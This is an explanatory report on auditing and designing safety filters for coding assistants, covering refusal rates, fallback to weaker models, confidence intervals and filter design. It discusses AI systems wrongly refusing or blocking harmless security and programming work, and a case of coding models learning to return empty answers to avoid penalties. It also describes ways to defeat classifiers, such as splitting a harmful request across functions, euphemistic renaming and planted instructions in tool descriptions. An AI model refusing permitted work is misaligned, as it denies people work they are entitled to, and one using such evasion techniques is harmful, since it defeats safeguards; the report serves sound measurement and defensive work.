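Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, comes closer to what a coding agent does. Claude Code passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over, for a combined pass rate of 22.0%. The testers reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, but these pass rates imply that Opus 4.8 took over in only about 15%. The 35% may include refusals that didn't lead to a switch. The classifier chose which tasks to reroute, so the lower pass rate on those tasks could be due to the weaker model, harder tasks, or both.

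Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic reports that Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding. If the 5.1-point gap isn't partly chance, the stricter safeguards turned a pass into a failure on at least one task in 20. They probably intervened on more tasks than that, because the Opus models that received the rerouted tasks would have solved some of them anyway.

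Calculating any of these scores requires knowing which model produced each answer. At launch, Claude Code recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, so a tester who saved only the answers would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

A model can also refuse harmless security work without any classifier. Two test sets measure the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. XSCode has 589 prompts about code, and CyberSecEval, Meta's suite of security tests for language models, includes 750 prompts that could pass for requests to help with an attack.

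Such a test can compare two models or show whether retraining made one more cautious. It can't give an everyday rate, because the prompts contain far more alarming language than ordinary programming does. The everyday rate is

*b* × *r*₁ + (1 − *b*) × *r*₂

Here *b* is the share of a developer's legitimate requests that sound dangerous, *r*₁ is the refusal rate on those requests, and *r*₂ is the refusal rate on the rest. The test estimates only *r*₁. Suppose a model refuses 10% of the requests that sound dangerous and none of the others. It would refuse 0.05% of all legitimate requests from a web developer for whom one in 200 sounds dangerous, and 5% from a malware analyst for whom half do.

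Even *r*₁ may be too high, because people who build these sets look for prompts likely to cause mistakes. Ordinary tasks, such as those Wu and colleagues used, are a better guide to *r*₂.

The result also depends on what counts as a refusal. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model to follow security rules without refusing harmless questions. During training, another language model sorted the coding model's answers to basic security questions into four groups: refusal, irrelevant, unsafe and appropriate. They counted every answer outside the appropriate group as over-refusal. That makes sense for training, where all three faults are undesirable, but a rate calculated this way would include irrelevant and unsafe answers in which the model refused nothing.

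An example from Liu and colleagues shows how hard it can be to label a refusal. A user asks for Python code that sends an email and tells the model to ignore security measures. The model declines, as the researchers intended, but a developer who wanted a throwaway script for a test server might reasonably consider the refusal a wrongful block.

Training can also reward refusal by accident. Liu and colleagues found that models learned to produce no code, because an empty answer contains no vulnerabilities. They then gave a full score only to secure code and a score of 0.8 to refusals.

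Researchers can use these sets to measure a misuse classifier only if they send the prompts through the finished product and record which blocks came from the classifier. Even then, short prompts would leave out the files, tool names and error messages that make up most of an agent's traffic.

### The case for strict tuning

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifier misses fewer dangerous ones. The margin also limits the damage from minor bypasses of the classifier, because the requests that get through are likely to be harmless ones that the margin would have blocked.

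The argument is strongest where one missed request could do enormous harm. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. Legitimate research can look very similar to weapons development. The developers of captopril, a blood-pressure drug, started from toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. People with bad intentions can claim to be doing such research, so a classifier that accepts every plausible explanation would be of little use.

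Anthropic also argues that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology. Fallback makes the less precise classifier easier to accept, because a developer whose request is wrongly blocked still gets an answer from a capable model.

The July classifier is harder to defend on these grounds. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities Fable 5 had identified for the Amazon researchers. It said the technique had unlocked routine defensive work. The new classifier therefore made debugging harder for ordinary users to block something attackers could get from other models. However, Anthropic developed the classifier while working with the government, which lifted the export controls on June 30. If the classifier helped secure that decision,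 accepting the extra blocks helped make Fable 5 available again.

The later reductions suggest that much of the original strictness was unnecessary. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards block about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's but are just as robust. If so, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks added no protection. Anthropic may have needed a better classifier to identify those blocks before it could remove them.

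## Calculating the false-positive rate and the cost of blocks

Anthropic reports changes such as "55% fewer blocks" without the underlying counts, so nobody else can check the figures or compare them with another vendor's. In a hypothetical audit that includes the counts, an auditor samples 150 repositories and from each one takes 20 suggestions that annotators have judged legitimate, for a total of 3,000. The filter blocks 36 of them, so its false-positive rate is 1.2%.

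| Suggestions blocked, out of 20 | Repositories | Total blocks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 | 1 (hospital records) | 8 |
| 4 | 1 (payroll) | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 0 | 128 | 0 |
| **Total** | **150** | **36** |

### The uncertainty in 1.2%

Another sample of 3,000 suggestions would probably not contain exactly 36 blocks. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. If many auditors each drew a sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

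The textbook interval adds and subtracts a margin around the observed rate, which works badly for rare events. With one block in 100 suggestions, it runs from −0.95% to 2.95%. NIST's *Confidence intervals* recommends the Wilson interval instead, partly because its lower limit can't be negative. For the same single block, it runs from 0.18% to 5.4%. The formula is

(*k* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± *z* √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4) / (*n* + *z*²)

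Here *k* is the number of blocks, *n* is the number of legitimate suggestions, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The part before the ± is the middle of the interval, calculated as the observed rate after adding about four imaginary suggestions, half of them blocked. This moves the middle slightly away from zero. The part after the ± is the margin, where *k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* reflects how much the number of blocks would vary by chance from sample to sample.

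For 36 blocks in 3,000 suggestions, the middle is 1.26% and the margin 0.39 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0.87% to 1.66%.

### Correcting for suggestions from the same repository

That interval is too narrow because the formula assumes the 3,000 suggestions are independent. Suggestions from one repository share column names and vocabulary, so if the filter blocks one, it is more likely to block another.

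The within-repository correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of all the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between repositories. An auditor can estimate it from the counts:

ρ = (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*m* − 1)*W*)

*B* is the variance of the repositories' block rates multiplied by *m*, the number of suggestions from each repository. *W* is the average variance within a repository. In the example, *B* is 0.0347 and *W* is 0.0107, so ρ is about 0.1.

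The design effect is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the measured rate:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

Dividing 3,000 by 2.9 gives an effective sample size of about 1,034, which means the 3,000 suggestions provide about as much information as 1,034 independent ones. With *n* = 1,034 and the rate still at 1.2%, the Wilson formula gives an interval of about 0.69% to 2.07%.

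Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested this correction on simulated texts with a correlation of about 0.1. The corrected Wilson intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, provided that they were also adjusted for the number of groups. The adjustment for groups makes little difference with 150 repositories but matters with ten. The simulated classifiers were wrong about 10% of the time, so the method is less well tested for error rates as low as 1%.

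Nobody has published ρ for blocks by a coding assistant's filter. In studies of model accuracy, its value varies widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a median of 0.034 for programming tasks from the same repository in SWE-bench Verified, and about 0.74 for maths problems built from the same template. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests industrial maintenance advice, reports about 0.9 for questions built from the same rule. With about 45 questions per rule, its design effect was roughly 40.

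| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Interval for 1.2% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3,000 | 0.87% to 1.66% |
| 0.034 | 1.6 | 1,823 | 0.79% to 1.81% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 1,034 | 0.69% to 2.07% |
| 0.74 | 15.1 | 199 | 0.36% to 3.88% |

Word-list blocks may well be more clustered than correct answers, because a single `gender` column can trigger the filter throughout a project.

An auditor who wants a narrower interval should add repositories before adding more suggestions per repository. At a correlation of 0.1, taking 40 suggestions from each of the 150 repositories doubles the total to 6,000 but raises the effective sample only from 1,034 to 1,224. Taking five from each of 600 repositories keeps the total at 3,000 and raises the effective sample to 2,143.

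### Weighting by what developers do

The audit took the same number of suggestions from every repository, but developers don't use an assistant equally in all of them. Weighting repositories equally can change the result. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from 12 repositories of very different sizes, and when Qiu chose repositories with equal probability, the average score was 3 to 4 percentage points below the score for all 500 tasks.

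To estimate the rate developers experience, the auditor can use the formula for stratified sampling, but weight each group of repositories by its share of legitimate requests instead of its share of the population. Suppose ten of the 150 repositories handle records about people and account for 18 of the 36 blocks. Their rate is 18 out of 200 suggestions, or 9%. The other 140 have 18 blocks in 2,800 suggestions, or 0.64%.

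| Share of requests from software with records about people | Weighted rate |
|---:|---:|
| 2% | 0.81% |
| 20% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 9.0% |

The first row might describe a product's users as a whole, the second a business-software company, and the last a hospital's programming team. Only the vendor's logs show the true shares for a whole product, though a company could count its own requests. An auditor who has to guess the weights should publish each group's rate so that readers can substitute weights of their own.

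A weighted rate needs its own confidence interval. One way to calculate it is to resample repositories at random within each group, with repeats allowed, recalculate the weighted rate, and do this a few thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) distinguishes this from resampling items within each repository, which suits a fixed set of repositories. A company auditing all of its own projects could resample items this way, but an auditor generalizing to GitHub should resample whole repositories.

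Resampling whole repositories gives unreliable confidence intervals when there are only a few repositories. In Qiu's tests on SWE-bench, 95% confidence intervals contained the true score 82% of the time with four repositories and 53% with two.

### Projects that the average hides

The filter blocked eight of the hospital project's 20 suggestions, or 40%. At that rate, a developer there who asks for 50 suggestions a day would lose about 20. Because 128 of the 150 repositories had no blocks, a vendor could truthfully report an average block rate of 1.2% even though its assistant works poorly for the hospital.

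The estimate for the ten repositories with records about people is imprecise because the group is small. Variation between the repositories reduces their 200 suggestions to an effective sample of about 51, and Anglin's adjustment for the small number of groups lowers it to 38. The interval around the 9% rate is therefore about 3% to 22%. This is enough to show that these repositories have a higher rate than the other 140, but the auditor should sample more of them before quoting a precise figure.

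A real audit of a different kind of classifier shows the same pattern. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of AI-written code on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, which they treated as entirely human-written. One version wrongly flagged 0.55% of all files, but 4.31% of Dart files and 8.9% of 16-line blocks of code. Reporting only the rate by file would have hidden how often the tool flagged human-written passages.

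Auditors should publish rates by programming language and application domain, with an interval for each, and report how many repositories, as a percentage, lose more than a stated share of their suggestions. In an invented audit of 150 repositories, two (1.3%) lost at least a fifth of their suggestions and together accounted for a third of all blocks.

Picking the worst group after seeing the results exaggerates its block rate, because bad luck helps give a group the highest rate. Eight blocks out of 20 is far too many to be due to chance if the true rate is 1.2%, but the hospital project's true rate could easily be below 40%. A fresh sample from that project would give a fairer estimate.

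Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 languages separately at the usual 5% level, on average one will appear unusual by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, includes standard corrections for multiple comparisons. In a published ranking of nine language models, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant after such a correction.

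### When the filter blocks nothing

If none of *n* independent suggestions is blocked, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. It comes from finding the rate *p* at which a run of *n* suggestions without a block would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Drug researchers use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group. Xu and colleagues' detector that did badly on Dart flagged none of 133 Rust files and none of 1,125 PHP files. If the files are independent, the upper limits are 2.3% for Rust and 0.27% for PHP. The detector's average is 0.55%, so the PHP result shows that it does better than average on PHP, but there are too few Rust files to show the same for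 Rust.

The approximation is meant for samples of more than 30. For one of the 128 repositories with no blocks in 20 suggestions, the exact upper limit is 14%.

Clustering raises the limit here too. With no blocks in 3,000 suggestions, the rule gives 0.1% if the suggestions are independent and 0.29% with an effective sample of 1,034. But an auditor can't estimate ρ from a sample without blocks, because all the outcomes are the same. The auditor can either borrow a value from a similar audit or assume the worst case, in which each repository counts as a single observation and the limit is 3/150, or 2%.

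A zero result also does little to distinguish between very low rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this for harmful answers, and the same arithmetic applies to blocks. Seeing no blocks in 520 trials is 0.77 times as likely when the true rate is 0.1% as when it is 0.05%.

All of this assumes the auditor would have noticed a block. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before interpreting a count of zero. A blocked autocomplete suggestion leaves only an empty space, so an auditor without the vendor's logs could easily record zero blocks for a filter that fires often.

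### Testing the same task with and without the word

An audit of ordinary code shows how often the filter blocks it, but not always why. Paired testing isolates the effect of one word. The auditor submits each task twice, once with the listed word and once with a neutral replacement, such as `kill_worker` and `stop_worker`, and changes nothing else. Here are invented results for 200 tasks:

| | Neutral version blocked | Neutral version passed |
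|---|---:|---:|
| **Listed version blocked** | 3 | 21 |
| **Listed version passed** | 2 | 174 |

The filter blocks 12% of the tasks with the listed word and 2.5% with the replacement, a difference of 9.5 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only the 23 tasks whose outcome changed, because the 177 with the same outcome both times don't show which version is blocked more often. The filter blocks 21 of the 23 only with the listed word and 2 only with the replacement. If the word made no difference, each of the 23 would be equally likely to be blocked in either version, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 15,000 tries.

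The three tasks blocked both with the word and in their neutral versions must contain something else that sets off the filter. Without the neutral versions, an auditor would have attributed those blocks to the word too.

Comparing the two versions of each task also reduces chance variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons for language models because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. The reduction here is small because few tasks are blocked in both versions. The standard error of the difference, a measure of its chance variation, falls from 2.5 to 2.3 percentage points.

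The replacement has to fit the code. FHIR fixes the name of its `gender` field, so replacing it with `pt_code` changes the task as well as the word. Comparing it with another standard field, such as the patient's birth date, would be more natural but would change more than one word. Testing a second neutral version, such as `halt_worker`, shows how much outcomes change when any name changes. This test matters most for output filters, because a new name in the prompt can lead the model to write a different suggestion.

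Variants of one task don't count as independent tasks. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) accounts for this by resampling each original example together with all its variants. Tasks from the same repository also need to be resampled together. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how rewording affects models that grade answers, reports that a script in an earlier version of its analysis inferred sources from item names and treated 250 items as independent, although they came in pairs from 125 records. Recording which repository each item came from avoids this problem.

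Auditors can also count the repositories in which the word made blocks more frequent. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) uses a similar count to compare two setups of the same coding agent. On SWE-bench Pro, one setup's solve rate was 13 percentage points higher overall and higher in all 11 repositories, so the result didn't depend on a single project.

A paired test doesn't give an everyday block rate. If the listed word appears in 1% of legitimate suggestions, an effect of 9.5 points adds only about 0.1 points to the overall rate.

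### Repeating the runs

The same prompt can pass once and be blocked the next time, because the model may write a different suggestion or the vendor may have changed the filter. For example, Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers in both July and August 2026. An outside auditor won't always hear about such changes.

Repeat runs help with the first problem. Miller suggests running each item several times and using the average as its score. Twenty runs of one prompt still count as one item, because they show how reliably the filter blocks that prompt but reveal little about other prompts. Repeat runs add nothing for a word-list filter checking fixed text unless the list changes.

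To detect changes to the filter, the auditor can choose about 100 prompts, including some that are blocked only sometimes, and rerun them every day of the audit. If the results shift by more than the usual variation between runs, the auditor should report results from before and after the shift separately. The two versions of each prompt should also run close together in time and in random order. If every `kill_worker` prompt runs on Monday and every `stop_worker` prompt on Friday, a midweek filter update could look like an effect of the word.

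### The cost of a block

A false-positive rate treats all blocks alike, but losing a one-line suggestion costs a developer much less than finding in the morning that an agent stopped overnight. An auditor should count each outcome separately and multiply it by the time it costs:

total cost = Σ (number of times an outcome occurs × average time lost)

Here are two invented filters, each tested on 10,000 legitimate requests:

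| Outcome | Minutes lost each time | Filter A: count | Filter A: minutes | Filter B: count | Filter B: minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Warning | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost suggestion | 0.5 | 70 | 35 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Truncated output | 2 | 8 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| Fallback | 5 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 40 |
| Halted agent run | 30 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 360 |
| **Total** | | **120** | **65** | **30** | **412.5** |

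Filter A blocks 1.2% of legitimate requests and Filter B blocks 0.3%, but Filter B wastes more than six times as much of developers' time. That figure uses a guess of 30 minutes lost per halted run, but Filter B wastes more time than Filter A as long as a halt loses more than about one minute.

The time developers lose to blocks is hard to measure. Logs can show how long a developer took to finish a line after a block, but the developer would have spent some of that time anyway. It is better to have developers do similar tasks with the filter on and off, in random order, and compare the times. Averages can hide a few very long delays, so the auditor should also report the median and the longest delays.

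Counting minutes leaves out tasks that never get finished. If a third of the runs that Filter B halts end in failure, Filter B causes four failed tasks per 10,000 requests, and Filter A causes none. For agents, the auditor can run the same tasks with and without the filter and count how many pass their tests each time. The gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench is a measurement of this kind.

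### What an audit report should state

- **Product:** the assistant, feature, model, version, account type, region and filter settings, with the dates of all runs.
- **Sample:** the population, the sampling method, the rules for excluding files and removing duplicates, and the amount of surrounding code in each prompt.
- **Unit of count:** what one item is, with the number of items and the number of repositories.
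- **Labels:** the policy, the annotators' agreement, and the rate with disputed items counted each way.
- **Raw counts:** legitimate and abusive items, and how many of each the filter stopped.
- **Source of each block:** word list, classifier, the model's own refusal, or unknown.
- **Uncertainty:** the interval, the method, and the within-repository correlation, including where its value came from.
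- **Weights:** the weighted and unweighted rates, and the source of the usage shares.
- **Groups:** rates by language and domain, the worst-hit projects, and upper limits for groups with no blocks.
- **Paired tests:** the words, their replacements, and all four counts for each pair.
- **Repeats:** the number of runs per item and any change in the daily check.
- **Cost:** the count for each outcome, the time lost, the tasks failed, and how the auditor measured them.
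- **Data:** the result for every item, with its repository, so that others can recalculate the rates under a different policy or set of weights.

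## Designing filters that leave ordinary code alone

Once an audit has found where a filter goes wrong, the builder has to decide what the filter should detect, what happens when it fires, what to tell the developer, and which tests a new version must pass. Vendors have published measurements for only a few of these choices, mostly for classifiers that guard against weapons. The evidence for the others comes from counts of words in code and from developers' complaints.

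### Different rules for different parts of a program

A filter can parse the code and apply a separate rule to each part. An identifier such as `kill_worker` names something inside the program, so the word list for identifiers needs little beyond slurs and insults. A comment is ordinary prose, which classifiers trained on developers' messages handle fairly well. String literals should get the strictest rule because customers may see text such as `"Learn to type, moron"` on their screens, while a variable called `moron_list` normally stays in the source code.

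For the disputed terms that Tan and colleagues counted, improving only the rule for identifiers would fix at most about a third of the wrongful blocks, because the other matches are in comments, documentation and other text. A short list for identifiers also misses some insults, such as `dumbassUser`. The code around a cursor is usually unfinished. For example, a line that ends at `if patient.gender ==` isn't valid Python, so the parser has to tolerate errors or rely on rough clues such as quotation marks.

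These rules work for filters that target offensive words but would be dangerous in a misuse classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that spreads a harmful question across several functions in a codebase and then tells the model to put the pieces together. Each function looks harmless, and a classifier that skipped function bodies would miss the attack.

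### Exempting standard names and project words

Programmers can't change language keywords, library functions such as `abort()`, or standard fields such as FHIR's `gender`, so a filter can exempt them. This could greatly reduce matches for some lists, since `abort` alone made up most of the identifier matches in JavaScript, TypeScript and Rust packages in the Linux Foundation scan. The exemption should cover a name only where it is used as that keyword, function or field, so that exempting `os.kill` doesn't also exempt "kill" in a threatening comment. Little abuse gets through, because standards bodies and library authors rarely put slurs in names. The main drawback is that somebody has to maintain the exemptions for every language and standard, including permitted values such as "female".

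A broader exemption covers any word already in the developer's project. It needs no upkeep and includes private vocabulary that a vendor could not predict. In the invented clinic application, it would prevent nearly all the output stalls.

However, anyone could then switch off the filter for a word by typing it once. A slur in one test file would allow the model to write it on the home page. The vendor can reduce this risk by letting a word pass only in the kind of place where the project already uses it, so that a word from one column name can appear in another but not in an error message. For offensive words, the remaining risk is small because the word is already in the developer's own code. Neither exemption should apply to a misuse classifier, because an attacker can put anything in a project.

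### Reading the prompt and the answer together

A filter needs context to distinguish a patient's race from a racist joke, and a list of exemptions can't provide it. Anthropic's weapons classifiers offer some evidence that context helps. An older version scored the prompt and the answer separately. Attackers got around it by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer appeared harmless without the prompt.

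Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with its prompt while the model is still writing. They set both systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and paid people to attack them. Attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often in the new system. It refused 0.038% of real traffic, compared with 0.073% for the old system, but needed 50% more computing power. The two systems guarded different Claude models, so the comparison isn't exact, and nobody has repeated it for offensive words in code.

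Users can get around this approach by inventing a context. Someone who wants the model to write slurs can ask for test data for a slur filter, and a filter that accepts real requests of this kind will also accept some fake ones. Accepting some fake requests seems tolerable when they ask for rude words, but not when they involve weapons.

### Requiring several hits

*Granite Code Models* (Mishra, Stallone and colleagues, 2024) describes the simple threshold IBM used to filter training data for its Granite models. IBM compiled a dictionary of hateful, abusive and profane keywords, counted how often they occurred in each code file, including its comments, and removed files with more hits than the threshold. It chose the threshold by looking at the distribution of counts and reading some of the files. The description of the filter doesn't give the threshold or the number of files removed.

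This method allows a file that contains one stray `kill`. It can be crude when filtering training data, because losing one good file among millions hardly matters. In a coding assistant, however, it would block files that repeat common domain terms, such as a patient-record file that could contain `gender` 30 times. Counting each distinct word once would fix that case, but a slur-detection script would still exceed the threshold. Most insults would also pass, because one word is usually enough for an insult. A count of hits is therefore more useful for deciding which text to examine further than for deciding what to block.

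Classifiers can similarly average scores over neighbouring tokens. Cunningham and colleagues averaged over 16 tokens during training so that one token with an unusually high score would not get a whole answer flagged. At a fixed flag rate of 0.1%, this helped their classifier stop more attacks. Averaging should also reduce wrongful blocks on a short name such as `kill_worker`, but it would dilute the score of a single slur just as much. It is therefore better suited to detecting weapons instructions, which usually run to many sentences, than to detecting insults.

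### A cheap check before a stronger one

A two-stage filter runs a lightweight check on everything and sends only suspicious items to a stronger classifier. If the first check escalates a share *e* of the traffic and the classifier refuses a share *r* of what it receives, the overall refusal rate is *e* × *r*. Even if most of the items the first check escalates are harmless, they are blocked only if the classifier also refuses them.

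Anthropic's latest published version of its weapons classifiers works this way. The first check is a linear probe, a simple formula that takes little compute and calculates a score from the model's internal activity. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused 0.05% of queries, or about one in every 110 escalated exchanges.

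Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Added computing cost (oldest = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attack attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

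The announcement, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which measured the increase in refusals on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The table gives a much lower starting point of 0.073%, and from there the drop is only about a third. Adding a first stage to the exchange classifier barely changed refusals at all. (The 0.05% is also a firing rate, because it includes any correct refusals.)

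The clear benefit of two stages is that they use less computing. The third design uses less than a fifth as much as the second and is about as hard to attack. By Anthropic's figures, the extra computing fell from 23.7% of what it takes to run the model to about 1%. This saving could reduce wrongful blocks indirectly, by letting the vendor run a better second classifier.

Abuse that the first check misses never reaches the second, so the first threshold has to be low. In the third design, it was low enough to flag the vast majority of Anthropic's own test attacks, which meant sending about 10% of traffic to the second check. For offensive text, a word list could be the first check, with a classifier then deciding whether `sex` is part of a patient record. The list would miss insults made of ordinary words. Speed also matters in autocomplete, and Microsoft estimates that its filters add 50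 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run.

### Scoring tool descriptions separately

An agent sends the same tool descriptions with every request, so one phrase that triggers a filter can block unrelated work. In *Azure OpenAI's Content Filter*, JaviMaligno reported that Azure blocked browser-automation tools described with phrases such as "click element" and "run script". A tool named `clickElement` failed but passed when renamed `activatePageItem`. Google's Gemini accepted the original wording. The post gives no counts or filter settings, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens. Famulare suspected a similar cause when Claude Code switched models after he typed "hello".

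When ngavranovic (2025), in *Azure OpenAI API*, asked why Azure had flagged a harmless prompt as a jailbreak, a Microsoft moderator replied that agent software often adds system prompts, records of tool calls and earlier messages, any of which can lead the filter to flag the whole request. According to Microsoft's documentation, however, the jailbreak and harm filters check the latest user message. Both accounts could be true if the agent software puts these additions in that message.

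A builder could score the fixed text once and then measure how much each request adds. Suppose the tool descriptions score 0.58 on their own and 0.61 with "hello" added, and the threshold is 0.60. A filter that checks only the total would block the greeting, although it adds only 0.03. A filter that also required the request to add at least 0.20 before blocking it would let the greeting through.

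This method could miss attacks in the tool descriptions, which may come from outsiders and contain instructions meant to hijack the model. The builder should therefore check each description when someone adds or changes it. Microsoft does something similar for retrieved documents, which developers can tag so that a separate filter checks them for planted instructions. Tool descriptions can also clarify a vague request. For example, "Run the next step" is more worrying if the agent controls laboratory equipment, so a biology classifier should still receive the tool descriptions.

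### Matching the response to the harm

When a filter fires, the assistant can attach a label for the application to use (annotate), warn the developer, generate another suggestion, fall back to a weaker model, or block. The choice depends on how likely the flag is to be right and on how much harm a block would prevent. If *p* is the chance that a flagged item is abusive, *h* the harm that blocking it prevents, and *c* the cost of a wrongful block, blocking is worthwhile when

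*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

With a precision of 0.89%, as in the example of a million suggestions, *h* has to be more than 111 times *c*.

An offensive variable name rarely meets that standard. A colleague can spot it in review, and renaming it usually takes a minute. A block also prevents little, because a developer who wants the name can type it. A warning takes a few seconds of a wrongly flagged developer's time and still gives a careless developer the chance to reconsider.

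For help with a biological weapon, *h* is so large that blocking can be worthwhile even if nearly every flag is wrong. But *h* includes only the harm that the block prevents, so it is smaller if the same help is easy to find elsewhere. Without this limit, a vendor could justify almost any block by imagining a bad enough disaster.

| What the filter finds | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| A disputed name, such as `slave_db` | Annotation or optional warning |
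| An insult the developer typed | Warning |
| An insult the model added | New suggestion |
| A long match with public code | Annotation with the licence, or block |
| Possible work on a software exploit | Fallback |
| Help with making a pathogen more dangerous | Block, or fallback to a model that can't provide the help |

Generating a new suggestion to replace a blocked one works only when the wording can change. If the model replaces a required `gender` field with `category`, the developer gets code that looks fine but fails later. The assistant should try once and, if the new suggestion is also blocked, explain the problem.

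Existing products limit what a builder can choose. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, Azure blocks content of medium or high severity by default, and any customer can limit blocking to high severity. Customers need approval to annotate hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm without blocking them. Only "managed customers" can apply, and according to the guide, it isn't currently possible to become one. Most builders who would prefer a warning about violent words therefore have to settle for the high threshold. They can still create several configurations and choose one for each request, so a company could use different settings for its hospital software and its public chatbot.

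Builders can choose whether to block matches with public code. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims if they follow its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. Under these rules, Azure customers who generate code may either block matches or annotate them, but those who annotate must comply with the licence that the annotation cites. The same rule applies to GitHub's products.

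Anthropic chooses the fallback model by the category of the blocked request. In its apps, blocked biology requests on Fable models currently go to Opus 5, and blocked offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Users can turn switching off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) write in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that when several agents work in one session, only the agent that was refused switches models. Hyrax points out that if a company has approved only Fable 5 for certain work, a fallback answer from Opus 4.8 may breach its policy.

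### Reasons, codes and appeals

A developer who knows why a suggestion was blocked can often get past the block quickly. For a word list, the message could be as simple as "Suggestion withheld: 'gender' on line 14 matched the offensive-language list", with buttons to show the suggestion anyway or report a mistake. Revealing the word gives away little, because a determined user could find it by deleting words one at a time.

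Software that handles blocked requests needs a machine-readable code as well as a message. When an Azure blocklist stops a prompt, Microsoft returns an error with the code `content_filter` and the name of the list. Anthropic uses five categories for refusals: `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm`, `reasoning_extraction` and `general_harms`, though some refusals have no category. Anthropic advises developers to display the accompanying explanation but not to write software that depends on its wording, which can change. An agent can use the category to choose its next step, such as trying another model after `cyber` or asking for a different prompt after `reasoning_extraction`.

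Anthropic has also made fallbacks easier to see. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues wrote that a fallback that happened before any output was "invisible" in a streamed answer, although it still appeared in the usage record at the end. Anthropic's current documentation describes a marker at the start of the answer that names both models and the category.

The category doesn't show which text caused the block. A precise location would help an attacker rewrite a dangerous request, so vendors have good reason to withhold it for weapons and exploits. But a user like Famulare then has to test tool names one by one. As a compromise, the vendor could reveal whether the cause was in the message, a file or a tool description.

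Developers whose code is wrongly blocked also need a way to appeal. Anthropic asks users to report mistakes with "Send feedback" and says that the reports help it narrow its safeguards. Microsoft's testing page has a feedback button and asks for the prompt and the error, but no private or sensitive information. That condition is hard to meet when the blocked text is a company's private code. In these instructions, neither company promises a decision on the individual block. A better appeal process would let developers submit a shortened example, give them an answer, and add confirmed mistakes to the tests for the next version.

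### Verified access and its burdens

When legitimate work looks the same as an attack, the vendor may need to know who is asking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, gives approved security professionals access to models with fewer blocks. It has three tiers (Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access), and individuals can apply only for Defense. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days.

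./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were working on. Claude Code found a problem that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The developer objected to waiting several days, giving up any exemption from data retention, and handing over an identity document, with no guarantee of approval. They turned to open-weight models, including GLM 5.3, which confirmed the problem and helped fix it.

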